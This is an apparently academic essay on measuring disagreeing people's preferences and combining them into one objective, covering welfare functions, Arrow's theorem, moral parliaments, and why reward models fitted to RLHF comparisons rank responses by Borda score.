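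Here p^k is the chance that the person chooses option A k times in a row. Single comparisons are enough to estimate the first term, 2p − 1. The second term is half of the first, so asking twice adds nothing to this estimate of the average. The third term contains new information, which is why a third answer separates the populations in the table.

The difference that can stay hidden shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and F is the Bradley–Terry curve, the hidden difference in Aiyer and Shao's lower bound shrinks by roughly a factor of four with each extra repeat. The number of repeats needed to rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ grows only like log(1/Δ), and that many are also sufficient.

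The number of repeats needed also depends on the method of analysis. The obvious method estimates each person's utility difference from their repeated answers, keeps the estimate within the possible range, and averages over people. This can require a number of repeats that grows like 1/Δ², because the estimates are biased. If someone's true difference is the largest possible, errors can only pull their estimate down, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias. Aiyer and Shao give two corrections, and another method that needs fewer answers. It randomly chooses how many times each person answers, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times, and it gives the long runs extra weight to make up for their rarity. In simulations, this method averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person.

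These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, given their utilities. People may remember their last choice and repeat it for consistency, which would make a weak preference look strong. The results also assume that the researcher knows how noisy people's choices are and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Someone whose preferences are twice as strong as another person's, but whose choices are twice as noisy, would show exactly the same pattern of choices as that person.

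### When one or two answers are enough

Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person can be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. They and Aiyer and Shao make different assumptions about how one person's preferences relate to each other, which is why the two papers' results appear to conflict.

Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of features, such as its warmth or length, and each person by a list of weights on those features. A response's utility to a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight on it. We can picture the weights as an arrow pointing towards what the person likes. Ge and colleagues assume that every arrow has length 1, that people answer without error, and that the researcher can find two responses whose features differ in any chosen direction.

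With two features, a person chooses the first response whenever the difference between the responses points within 90 degrees of their arrow. Suppose we pick the direction of this difference at random for each question, then record that direction if the person chooses the first response and zero otherwise. The parts perpendicular to the person's arrow cancel, so the average record points along the arrow. Its length is 1/π for everyone, so each question can go to a different person. Multiplying the average record by π gives the population's average arrow, from which we can calculate the average utility of every response.

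One comparison per person still can't reveal how much people differ. If half the population has one arrow and the other half has the exact opposite, every question splits the population 50–50, whichever way the arrows point. Optimizing an objective that gives weight to inequality requires knowing their direction, because it determines which responses would please one half and upset the other, and which would leave everyone indifferent. Ge and colleagues prove that asking each person two different questions identifies the entire distribution of arrows, because the answers show how people's choices on one question are correlated with their choices on the other. A single graded question, in which each person says whether they strongly prefer one response, also identifies the whole distribution for almost any threshold of "strongly".

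Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar conclusion for linear utilities when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary, identifying the distribution takes at least two comparisons per annotator, and two are enough under mild conditions. Their paper's title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", meaning feedback on three responses instead of two. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) also take the result as a reason to collect ternary or richer feedback, since binary labels mix subpopulations together.

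The positive and negative results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about people's utilities. In the arrow model, every arrow has length 1, so a person who hardly cares about the difference between A and C must care about some other difference, which questions about other pairs can reveal. In the table, the eighty people with mild preferences might have mild preferences about everything. Aiyer and Shao allow any relationship between a user's utilities for different options, so answers about other pairs tell us nothing about A and C, and we can learn more only by repeating the same question.

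The main difference is the assumed structure rather than noise, since Ge and colleagues extend their results for several questions to Bradley–Terry answers. This structure is a strong assumption in two ways. First, the features have to include everything that people care about, including interactions such as liking long answers only when they are friendly. Second, giving every arrow the same length assumes that everybody cares equally overall. If twenty people's arrows were five times as long as everyone else's, their error-free answers would be the same as if the lengths were equal, and the method would count their preferences at a fifth of their true strength.

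### Choosing from three options

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the utilities of all the options follow a joint Gaussian distribution across the population, whose covariances describe which options the same people tend to like. The paper proves that infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates, so it asks people to pick the best of three options instead. It proves that these choices leave only one distribution, once the researcher fixes a zero point and a scale for the utilities.

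Suppose options A, B and C have the same average utility, so that each wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. If people's tastes for the three are independent and equally varied, each option wins a third of the three-way choices. If A and B are near-copies that appeal to the same people, C wins about half of the three-way choices and A and B share the rest. Pairwise win rates can't distinguish these two cases because they are 50 percent in both.

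The Gaussian assumption also rules out the problem in the table, because a Gaussian is symmetric and so the option that wins more than half of the comparisons always has the higher average utility. *The Sign Estimator* likewise relies on a symmetry assumption to recover averages. Neither approach is reliable when a small minority cares far more than everyone else, which is common for things like offensive content or religious rules. A single best-of-three answer per person also can't show how much of the variation is lasting, because the random utility includes both passing moods and settled tastes.

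Showing a third option can change how people choose between the other two. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) describes an example called the compromise effect. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to choose the good one. If an outstanding product for $25 replaces the mediocre one, they are more likely to choose the excellent one. No fixed ranking of the good and excellent products explains both choices. A researcher who fits a model with fixed utilities to these choices would mistake the effect for information about people's tastes.

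### Timing the answers

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time that each person takes to choose. They assume the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches +b or −b. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the person's utility difference. The probability of choosing the first option is then

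1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale. The model adds a prediction that people with stronger preferences decide faster. In the earlier example, the divided population would on average take about a quarter less time than the indifferent one. In the first population in the table, people would on average choose C faster than A, because the twenty people with strong preferences mostly choose C. In the mirror image, they would choose A faster.

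Echenique and colleagues derive a way to weight each choice (+1 for one option, −1 for the other) by its response time so that the weighted average equals the average utility difference. This works for any distribution of preferences within a bounded range, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The researcher doesn't need to know b in advance, because it can be inferred from the pattern of very fast answers.

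The experiment tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The choices were treated as anonymous, and the goal was to recover the average of the preferences fitted separately to each participant. On a measure of similarity where 1 means the same direction, the method reached about 0.998, while the usual analysis of choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The extra information therefore improved the estimate, but there was little room for improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how the method would do in a population where a minority has intense preferences.

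The method depends on everyone having the same threshold b. A cautious person with a high threshold takes longer to choose, so their preference would look weaker than it is. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way to measure and compare how strongly people feel, but the common unit comes from assuming a common threshold. Long texts also pose a practical problem, because people spend much of the response time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for time not spent deciding, but reading speed varies between people and between texts.

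### Lasting disagreement, noise and forced choices

A 50 percent win rate has another possible explanation, which is that people would have preferred not to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, allow a person to favour one option, favour the other, or give some third answer such as "equal", "can't compare" or a refusal. If the survey forces a choice, they assume that the person flips a fair coin in place of the third answer. They then describe the population's response to a question with three numbers:

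- μ, the share of choices for A minus the share for C
- τ, the variance between people in their own average answer, counting A as +1 and C as −1
- α, the share of answers that would have been neither A nor C

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. If μ is zero, everyone might be choosing at random between options they distinguish (τ = 0, α = 0), half the population might always favour one option and half the other (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody might have wanted to choose (τ = 0, α = 1). Even when A wins 70 percent of comparisons, between 0 and 60 percent of the answers could be coin flips.

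Asking the same person twice identifies τ. Saravanan and colleagues show that

(how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2

In the divided population from the start of this section, two people disagree 50 percent of the time, and one person's two answers differ 21 percent of the time. The difference is 29 points, so τ is 0.58. In the indifferent population, both figures are 50 percent, so τ is zero. Researchers can identify α directly by letting people decline to choose. They need both kinds of data to learn all three numbers.

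Each explanation calls for a different response. If people are just inconsistent, a developer can average over more answers. If they have lasting differences, the developer might personalise the system. If they didn't want to choose, the developer should find out why. Saravanan and colleagues used simulated data to test rules for choosing among these responses. The rules did little better than guessing when simulated annotators answered each question once and had to pick an option. They became reliable only when annotators both answered questions repeatedly and could decline to choose. The simulations used the same model as the proofs, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show that real annotators behave this way.

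Two of the assumptions look doubtful for real annotators. Someone who can't decide may always pick the longer response or the one on the left. This habit would shift μ and look like a lasting preference when the researcher repeats the question. Even a correct value of τ doesn't determine which option has the higher average utility, since both populations in the table have μ = 0 and τ = 0.16.

A single "neither" button also combines different states of mind. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes people who find a comparison clear, people who find it morally weighty but feel conflicted, and people who think the stakes are too low to matter. Forced comparisons record the same answer from all three groups, though it may not deserve the same moral authority in each case. Someone torn between honesty and kindness tells us less by choosing than someone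 with no doubt, but may care much more about the outcome.

### What a survey designer should collect

The easiest improvement is to keep an anonymous identifier with each answer, so that answers from the same person can be linked. Each person should then answer at least two different questions, because under the linear models this makes it possible to learn the whole distribution instead of only an average.

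A smaller group should also answer some questions more than once, days apart and mixed in with other questions, to make it harder for people to copy a remembered answer. If the aim is to rank options by average utility without relying on a model of features, a few of these people need to answer the same question many times. As the table shows, two repeats are enough to estimate lasting disagreement but not to rank the options this way.

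Everyone should be able to decline to choose, with a short follow-up question about whether the options seemed equal, too hard to compare or not worth the effort. This method needs relatively few answers. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantees require sixteen times as many repeated pairs as answers with an option to decline. It would also help to ask how strong the preference is and to record response times along with the length of the texts. Best-of-three questions are worth adding if the designer wants to know which options appeal to the same people, preferably with the third option varied to check for compromise effects.

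I would trust all of these methods more if a few dozen participants also did standard gambles on the same outcomes. Gambles measure the relative sizes of a person's preferences without inferring them from how inconsistently or slowly the person chooses. They would show whether the people these methods classify as nearly indifferent really are.

These answers, even in combination, don't provide a common unit for different people's utilities. A designer can set one by assuming that everyone has the same arrow length, the same noise, the same decision threshold or the same meaning of "strongly". The designer should state which assumption the estimates use and check whether another would change the ranking of the options.

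## Once the distribution is known, what should be maximised?

Suppose that a survey recovered everyone's utility function exactly. In the running example, we would know for certain that sixty people value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the other forty value them in reverse. An AI system acting for all hundred would still need a single objective. A welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number to maximise. The usual one is expected utility under the population distribution:

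W(o) = Σₖ pₖuₖ(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(o)

Here pₖ is the share of people who hold utility function uₖ, and n is the number of people. The two sums are equal because each utility function appears in the second one once for every person who holds it. Dividing by n doesn't change which option ranks highest, so maximising expected utility under the distribution is the same as maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. Adding up different people's utilities is a moral position, though the word "expected" makes it look like ordinary decision theory.

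### Uncertainty and disagreement

If the 60 and 40 percent are credences, expected utility theory does support the average. An agent that chooses A takes a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst, and the theory ranks gambles by their expected utility. Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it maximising expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to one theory. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes it as the approach with the most sustained recent support.

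Even here, the agent needs a common scale for the competing functions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, imagine someone who is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 percent to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views put the same value on saving a life, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should not lie even to save billions of people. A theory with almost no credence can therefore determine nearly every decision if the values it assigns are large enough.

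If the percentages are shares of a population, choosing A is not a gamble, so the argument from expected utility doesn't apply. The axioms of expected utility theory constrain only how one person trades off their own possible futures. Maximising the average trades one person's loss against another's gain, which needs a separate justification.

### Harsanyi's two arguments for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi offered two such arguments in the 1950s. In one, an impartial observer has to choose between A, B and C with an equal chance of being each of the hundred people, so population shares become probabilities. The observer has a 60 percent chance of being someone who values A at 1, which gives A an expected utility of 0.6, the highest of the three. Averaging is therefore rational for the observer, but concluding that it is right for society requires the moral premise that we should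 choose as the observer would. John Rawls also asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", but concluded that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem, needs no veil. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises for a fixed population choosing between lotteries:

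- Each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which orders the lotteries by how good they are for everyone together, obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The last premise is a Pareto principle. Economists call this version "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. From these premises it follows that a weighted sum of people's utilities represents the overall ranking:

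V(o) = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ(o), with every aᵢ greater than zero

In the running example, a coin toss between A and C gives everyone in both groups an expected utility of 0.5. B also gives everyone 0.5, so all hundred people are indifferent between B and the toss, and by the Pareto premise society is indifferent too. Because society's ranking obeys expected utility theory, V(B) must equal ½V(A) + ½V(C). B therefore lies halfway between A and C and can never beat both.

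The general proof works the same way. The Pareto premise implies that V depends only on people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half puts each person's expected utility midway between its values under the two lotteries, and does the same to V. Other mixing proportions give the corresponding weighted averages, and only a linear function behaves like this. The weights are positive because V must rise when one person becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off.

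Harsanyi thought this was a strong case for utilitarianism because it relies "merely on Pareto-optimality and on the Bayesian rationality postulates" (quoted in Mongin, 1994). Critics have attacked both the premises and the step from the theorem to utilitarianism.

One objection is that the theorem proves that some set of weights exists but doesn't require them to be equal. In the example, equal weights select A, but C wins if each of the forty gets twice the weight of each of the sixty, and the theorem permits either weighting. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi's premises lead at most to weighted utilitarianism.

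Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised another objection, that the utilities may not measure well-being. The traveller in the earlier example is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. Bangkok might give this person three quarters of the benefit of Cardiff, or it might give only half and the person dislikes risk. Bangkok's utility is 0.75 in both cases, and Harsanyi's sum uses that number. A utilitarian who wants to add up well-being would need to know which case is true.

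Harsanyi replied that anyone who chose policies by adding these utilities, but refused to call them welfare, would be a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was free to give them one, and the dispute is about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead try to answer Sen formally by strengthening the theorem's assumptions. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that the critics had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but doesn't accept that this settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour. Whether or not these utilities should be called welfare, a system that maximises elicited utilities treats people's attitudes to risk as part of what they value, and its designers should decide whether they want that.

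The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise in 1967. Suppose the hundred people were split fifty-fifty. Choosing A gives half of them no chance of their favourite, while tossing a coin between A and C gives everyone a chance. Many people would call the toss fairer and therefore better. But the toss's value under V is the average of V(A) and V(C), so the toss can't be better than both. People who think equality matters in itself may also reject the Pareto premise. They could prefer B, where everyone gets 0.5, to a toss that is certain to leave some people with 1 and others with 0.

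### Comparing one person's utilities with another's

Suppose we double the forty people's utilities, so that they value A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. Their choices between gambles stay the same, but the averages become 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C, so the winner changes from A to C. If we instead multiply the forty's original utilities by 1.5, the three options tie. Anyone who concludes that A is best is therefore assuming that each of the forty gains less than 1.5 times as much from a switch from A to C as each of the sixty loses.

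The most common way to fix the scales is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. In medical studies the worst outcome is often death. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, explain that researchers add the patient's own death to the list of outcomes because they presume it is equally bad for everyone. That presumption is an interpersonal comparison, and it has large effects. Suppose one patient would accept a 1 percent risk of death to avoid a miscarriage, and another 20 percent. On this scale a miscarriage lowers the first patient's utility by 0.01 and the second's by 0.2, so averaging utilities gives the second patient's wish to avoid one twenty times the weight. That is right if the second patient dreads miscarriage more, but wrong if they only fear death less.

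Without a common floor, the 0-to-1 scale gives more weight to people who sort options into good and bad with little in between. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with moral theories. Sophie gives 1 percent credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. On the 0-to-1 scale, the lie is as bad under the first theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the second, so Sophie must tell the truth.

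They prefer to give every utility function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Suppose there are ten options. One person values five at 1 and five at 0. The other values one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. The second person's utilities are less spread out, so equalising the variances multiplies them by about 2.2 relative to the first person's. This favours people with strong feelings about a few unusual options, at least when those options are at stake.

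Sen had mentioned another possible scale, with the worst option at 0 and each person's utilities adding up to 1. This scale greatly favours people who like few options. Someone who likes one option in ten would value it at 1, while someone who likes nine of the ten equally would value each at 1/9.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these scales by whether they give each utility function an "equal say". They formalise this idea in two ways, and equal variance is the only scale they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both. They also distinguish three purposes a scale might serve. It could be a claim about how strongly people feel, a rule of fairness that stops people with extreme preferences from deciding everything, or a convention for reaching agreement when there is no fact to discover. Giving each person an equal say is a good reason to use equal variance for the second and third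 purposes. Equal variance is doubtful as a claim about feelings, because it gives someone who barely cares about any of the options the same spread as someone whose life depends on them. If the forty did care twice as much, equalising variances would hide that difference, just as the 0-to-1 scale does.

With these scales, the result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we add D, which everyone thinks is bad. The forty value it at 0, the same as A. The sixty think it is as far below C as C is below A, so their 0-to-1 scale now gives 1 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. The averages become 0.6 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.7 for C and 0 for D. Adding an option that nobody would choose changes the winner from A to C, and the same happens under equal variance.

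To avoid such reversals, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues fix the scale across all the options the decision-maker might ever face. They show that setting the scale separately for each decision can lead to choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The drawback is that someone has to specify how likely each possible option is before anyone can calculate the variance.

People can also exploit the scale. With the original three options, the forty could pretend to like B as much as C. That would raise B's average to 0.7, enough to beat A, and each of the forty would get 0.5 instead of 0. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on the same problem, no scaling method is immune to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one utility function decide everything.

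### Maximin and Nash welfare

Other welfare functions give more weight to people who would do badly. Maximin, the rule that Rawls favoured, ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. A and C each leave somebody with 0, and B leaves everybody with 0.5, so B ranks first. Nash welfare multiplies everyone's utilities instead of adding them. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so A and C both score zero and B ranks first again. Under Nash welfare, equal proportional changes count equally, so doubling one person's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 makes up for halving another's from 1 to 0.5.

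Both rules conflict with Harsanyi's premises, which don't allow B to beat both A and C. If we use maximin to score the final outcomes, B is better than a coin toss between A and C, although all hundred people are indifferent between B and the toss. This violates the Pareto premise. If we instead apply maximin to people's expected utilities, the toss scores 0.5, the same as B, but society then values the toss more highly than either A or C, which expected utility theory forbids. Someone who thinks B is the obvious compromise has to give up one of the premises.

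The rules also require different comparisons between people. The table shows which option wins after each change to the forty people's utilities. None of the changes affects how these people choose between gambles.

| Change to the forty's utilities | Average | Maximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B |
| Multiply by 2 | C | B | B |
| Add 1 | A | A | A |

The average needs a common unit but not a common zero point, because adding a constant to someone's utilities raises every option's average equally. Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, because doubling the forty's utilities multiplies every option's score by 2⁴⁰. It does need a meaningful zero for each person, which in bargaining theory, where the rule comes from, is what that person gets if negotiations fail. Maximin requires comparable levels of utility, because it depends on who is worse off than whom. Changing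 the unit doesn't affect its result here, but in other examples it would.

With zero set at each person's worst outcome, maximin and Nash welfare are extremely protective of the worst-off person. Suppose that 99 people preferred A, one preferred C, and B was worth just 0.01 to everybody. Both rules would still choose B, and 99 people would lose almost everything they wanted so that one person could get 0.01. With a lower zero point, Nash welfare would give more weight to the majority, so the choice of zero matters as much for Nash welfare as the choice of unit does for the average.

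### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It may seem safer to avoid these comparisons and use only people's rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this doesn't work either. Arrow wanted a rule that could take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a complete and transitive ranking for society. The rule also had to meet three conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
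- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equal groups. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The hundred people in the running example avoid this problem only because they hold just two different rankings.

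The second condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and rules that award points for each place in a ranking violate it. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a single reward model to comparisons amounts, in an idealised case, to using one of these rules, the Borda count.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't show that every collective decision is arbitrary. More information about people's preferences can make it possible to meet his conditions, but it has to allow comparisons between people. Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough if everyone's utilities still have their own arbitrary zero and unit. If the units are comparable across people, we can meet all of Arrow's conditions by adding utilities. Maximin also meets them if utility levels are comparable.

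Adding D changed the winner because the 0-to-1 scale fills in the missing comparison using the other options on the list, so the ranking of A and C depends on D. Real information about how much people care would not change when someone added another option. Standard gambles alone are therefore not enough to avoid Arrow's theorem, however precisely they measure each person's utilities.

### When people also disagree about the facts

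Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which people disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

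Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice, who is 90% sure it is red, expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob, who is 90% sure it is green, expects the same. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20, so both prefer the bet. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two ways of dividing the cake, so it could let the colour decide, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.

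Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived the form that the objective must take instead. The robot uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person. It then multiplies each person's weight by the probability that they gave to what the robot has since observed:

current weight of person j = wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights shift to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) implements a simple agent of this kind and studies how its priorities change in a small environment.

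After three independent observations like the red cake, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's, so Bob would have almost no influence, even over decisions unrelated to his mistake. He would have agreed to this at the start because he expected to be right.

His agreement probably doesn't justify the policy. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and splitting the cake produces 40. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a unanimous preference shouldn't bind society when people hold it for conflicting reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Both therefore expect to gain, although they can't both be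 right. If each had a 50 percent chance of winning, the duel would be worth −2 to each.

The problem is general. As Gilboa and colleagues report, Mongin proved in 1995 that a society can't have one utility function and one probability for each event and still respect every unanimous preference, unless it adopts one person's preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds a similar conflict when people hold a range of probabilities for each event, even if everyone has the same range.

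Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by weakening the Pareto principle. Society has to be indifferent between two options when everybody is, but only if everybody also agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of people's utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. With equal weights, society would treat the cake as equally likely to be red or green, and would split it.

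The choice between these approaches depends on what the objective is for. Critch and Russell are concerned with parties who might otherwise refuse to share a system, such as two countries that could end up racing to build their own, so it matters that both parties find the arrangement attractive. But when designers estimate values from a survey, nobody is negotiating, and there is little reason to settle bets that nobody made. It makes more sense to combine people's tastes and take probabilities from the best available evidence. Greaves cites a related argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

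This also affects what a survey should ask. A standard gamble states its probabilities, so the answers reveal tastes. Answers to a question about whether an AI system should refuse to discuss drug doses also depend on beliefs about who would be harmed. Two people could give the same answer for incompatible reasons, and averaging their answers would treat them as having the same values.

### A parliament instead of an average

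When the distribution represents credences, bargaining is an alternative to averaging. Newberry and Ord develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But the delegates believe that an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning, so even a majority has a reason to compromise with small groups.

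If the running example describes credences, the first utility function has sixty delegates and the second has forty. The sixty expect 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from voting for A, which is more than the 0.5 they would get from B, so they refuse to compromise and A wins. If B were worth 0.7 to both sides, the sixty would prefer it to a 60 percent chance of A, the forty would prefer it to a 40 percent chance of C, and B would win.

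Averaging also selects B in that case, but it would select C if the second function were multiplied by five. The parliament would still choose B, because each delegate compares the options using only their own utility function. The parliament therefore needs no common scale, and a theory doesn't get more delegates because it assigns enormous stakes to a choice.

Newberry and Ord also apply the model to Kira, who is choosing dinner. Kira gives 40 percent credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 percent to one that includes pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that includes all animals, and 20 percent to one that forbids eating pork. If she followed the most likely theory, she would order the pork pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on lentil curry, which is few delegates'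 first choice but is not strongly opposed by any of them.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives a reason to want such compromises. A system that optimises several objectives at once might follow a path that scores very well on one or a few of them but very badly on most of the others. The survey suggests building in a preference for the middle of the range, but warns that political manoeuvring between the parts of a system may be undesirable.

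The parliament can produce the same cycles as majority voting. If it takes decisions one at a time, delegates can't give way on a minor issue in return for a more important one, so the decisions may be worse by every theory's standards than they needed to be. Considering all decisions together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. The outcome also depends on voting and bargaining rules that Newberry and Ord leave partly open.

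The model is harder to apply to a population because real people, unlike imaginary delegates, would notice that the lottery never took place and the largest group always won. That group would then stop compromising. Actually holding the lottery would preserve the incentive to compromise, but could sometimes impose a choice that almost everybody rejects.

A decision about dividing resources may not require picking a single winner. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, though earlier accounts of moral uncertainty don't support it.

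## What does a single reward fitted to people who disagree optimise?

Developers of language models rarely choose explicitly among welfare functions. When they fit one reward model to annotators who disagree, the fitting procedure itself combines the annotators' preferences, and in an idealised case we can work out which rule it follows. In this case there is a single prompt, the developer knows how often people in the population prefer each response to each of the others, and the reward model can give each response any score.

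### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that response to another drawn at random from those being compared. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century.

Fitting the reward means choosing scores that minimise the average penalty, log(1 + e^(−gap)). Take a response y and a rival z, and let q be the model's current prediction of how often y wins. Raising y's score slightly reduces the penalty on each comparison that y won, at a rate of 1 − q, and increases the penalty on each comparison that y lost, at a rate of q. If y really wins a share P of these comparisons, the net benefit is P(1 − q) − (1 − P)q, which equals P − q. At the best fit, no small change to y's score helps, so these differences average to zero over all the rivals:

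average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. The fitted model therefore matches every response's average win rate, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

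In the running example, suppose all hundred people always choose the option they prefer. A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 60 percent of the time, so the Borda scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The fitted rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They predict that A beats B 57 percent of the time and C 63 percent. Both predictions are wrong, but they average to the correct 60 percent.

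Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, again assuming that a single set of scores had generated the results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the ranking result for RLHF and worked out what it means when annotators disagree. The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the original policy.

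If people choose without error, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. How strongly someone prefers one response to another then matters only through the number of other responses they rank between the two. In the running example, the percentiles happen to equal the utilities, so the Borda scores match the averages in the original table. If we double the forty people's utilities, the average favours C, but the fitted reward still favours A.

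Some developers collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

### When the highest reward goes to the wrong response

Suppose sixty people prefer response x to response y by 0.1, and forty prefer y by 0.9. On average, y is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, x wins 60 percent of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts x ahead by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the original policy produced the two responses equally often, RLHF with β at 10 would make it produce x 98 percent of the time.

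Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward therefore discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grant. Omitting it is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

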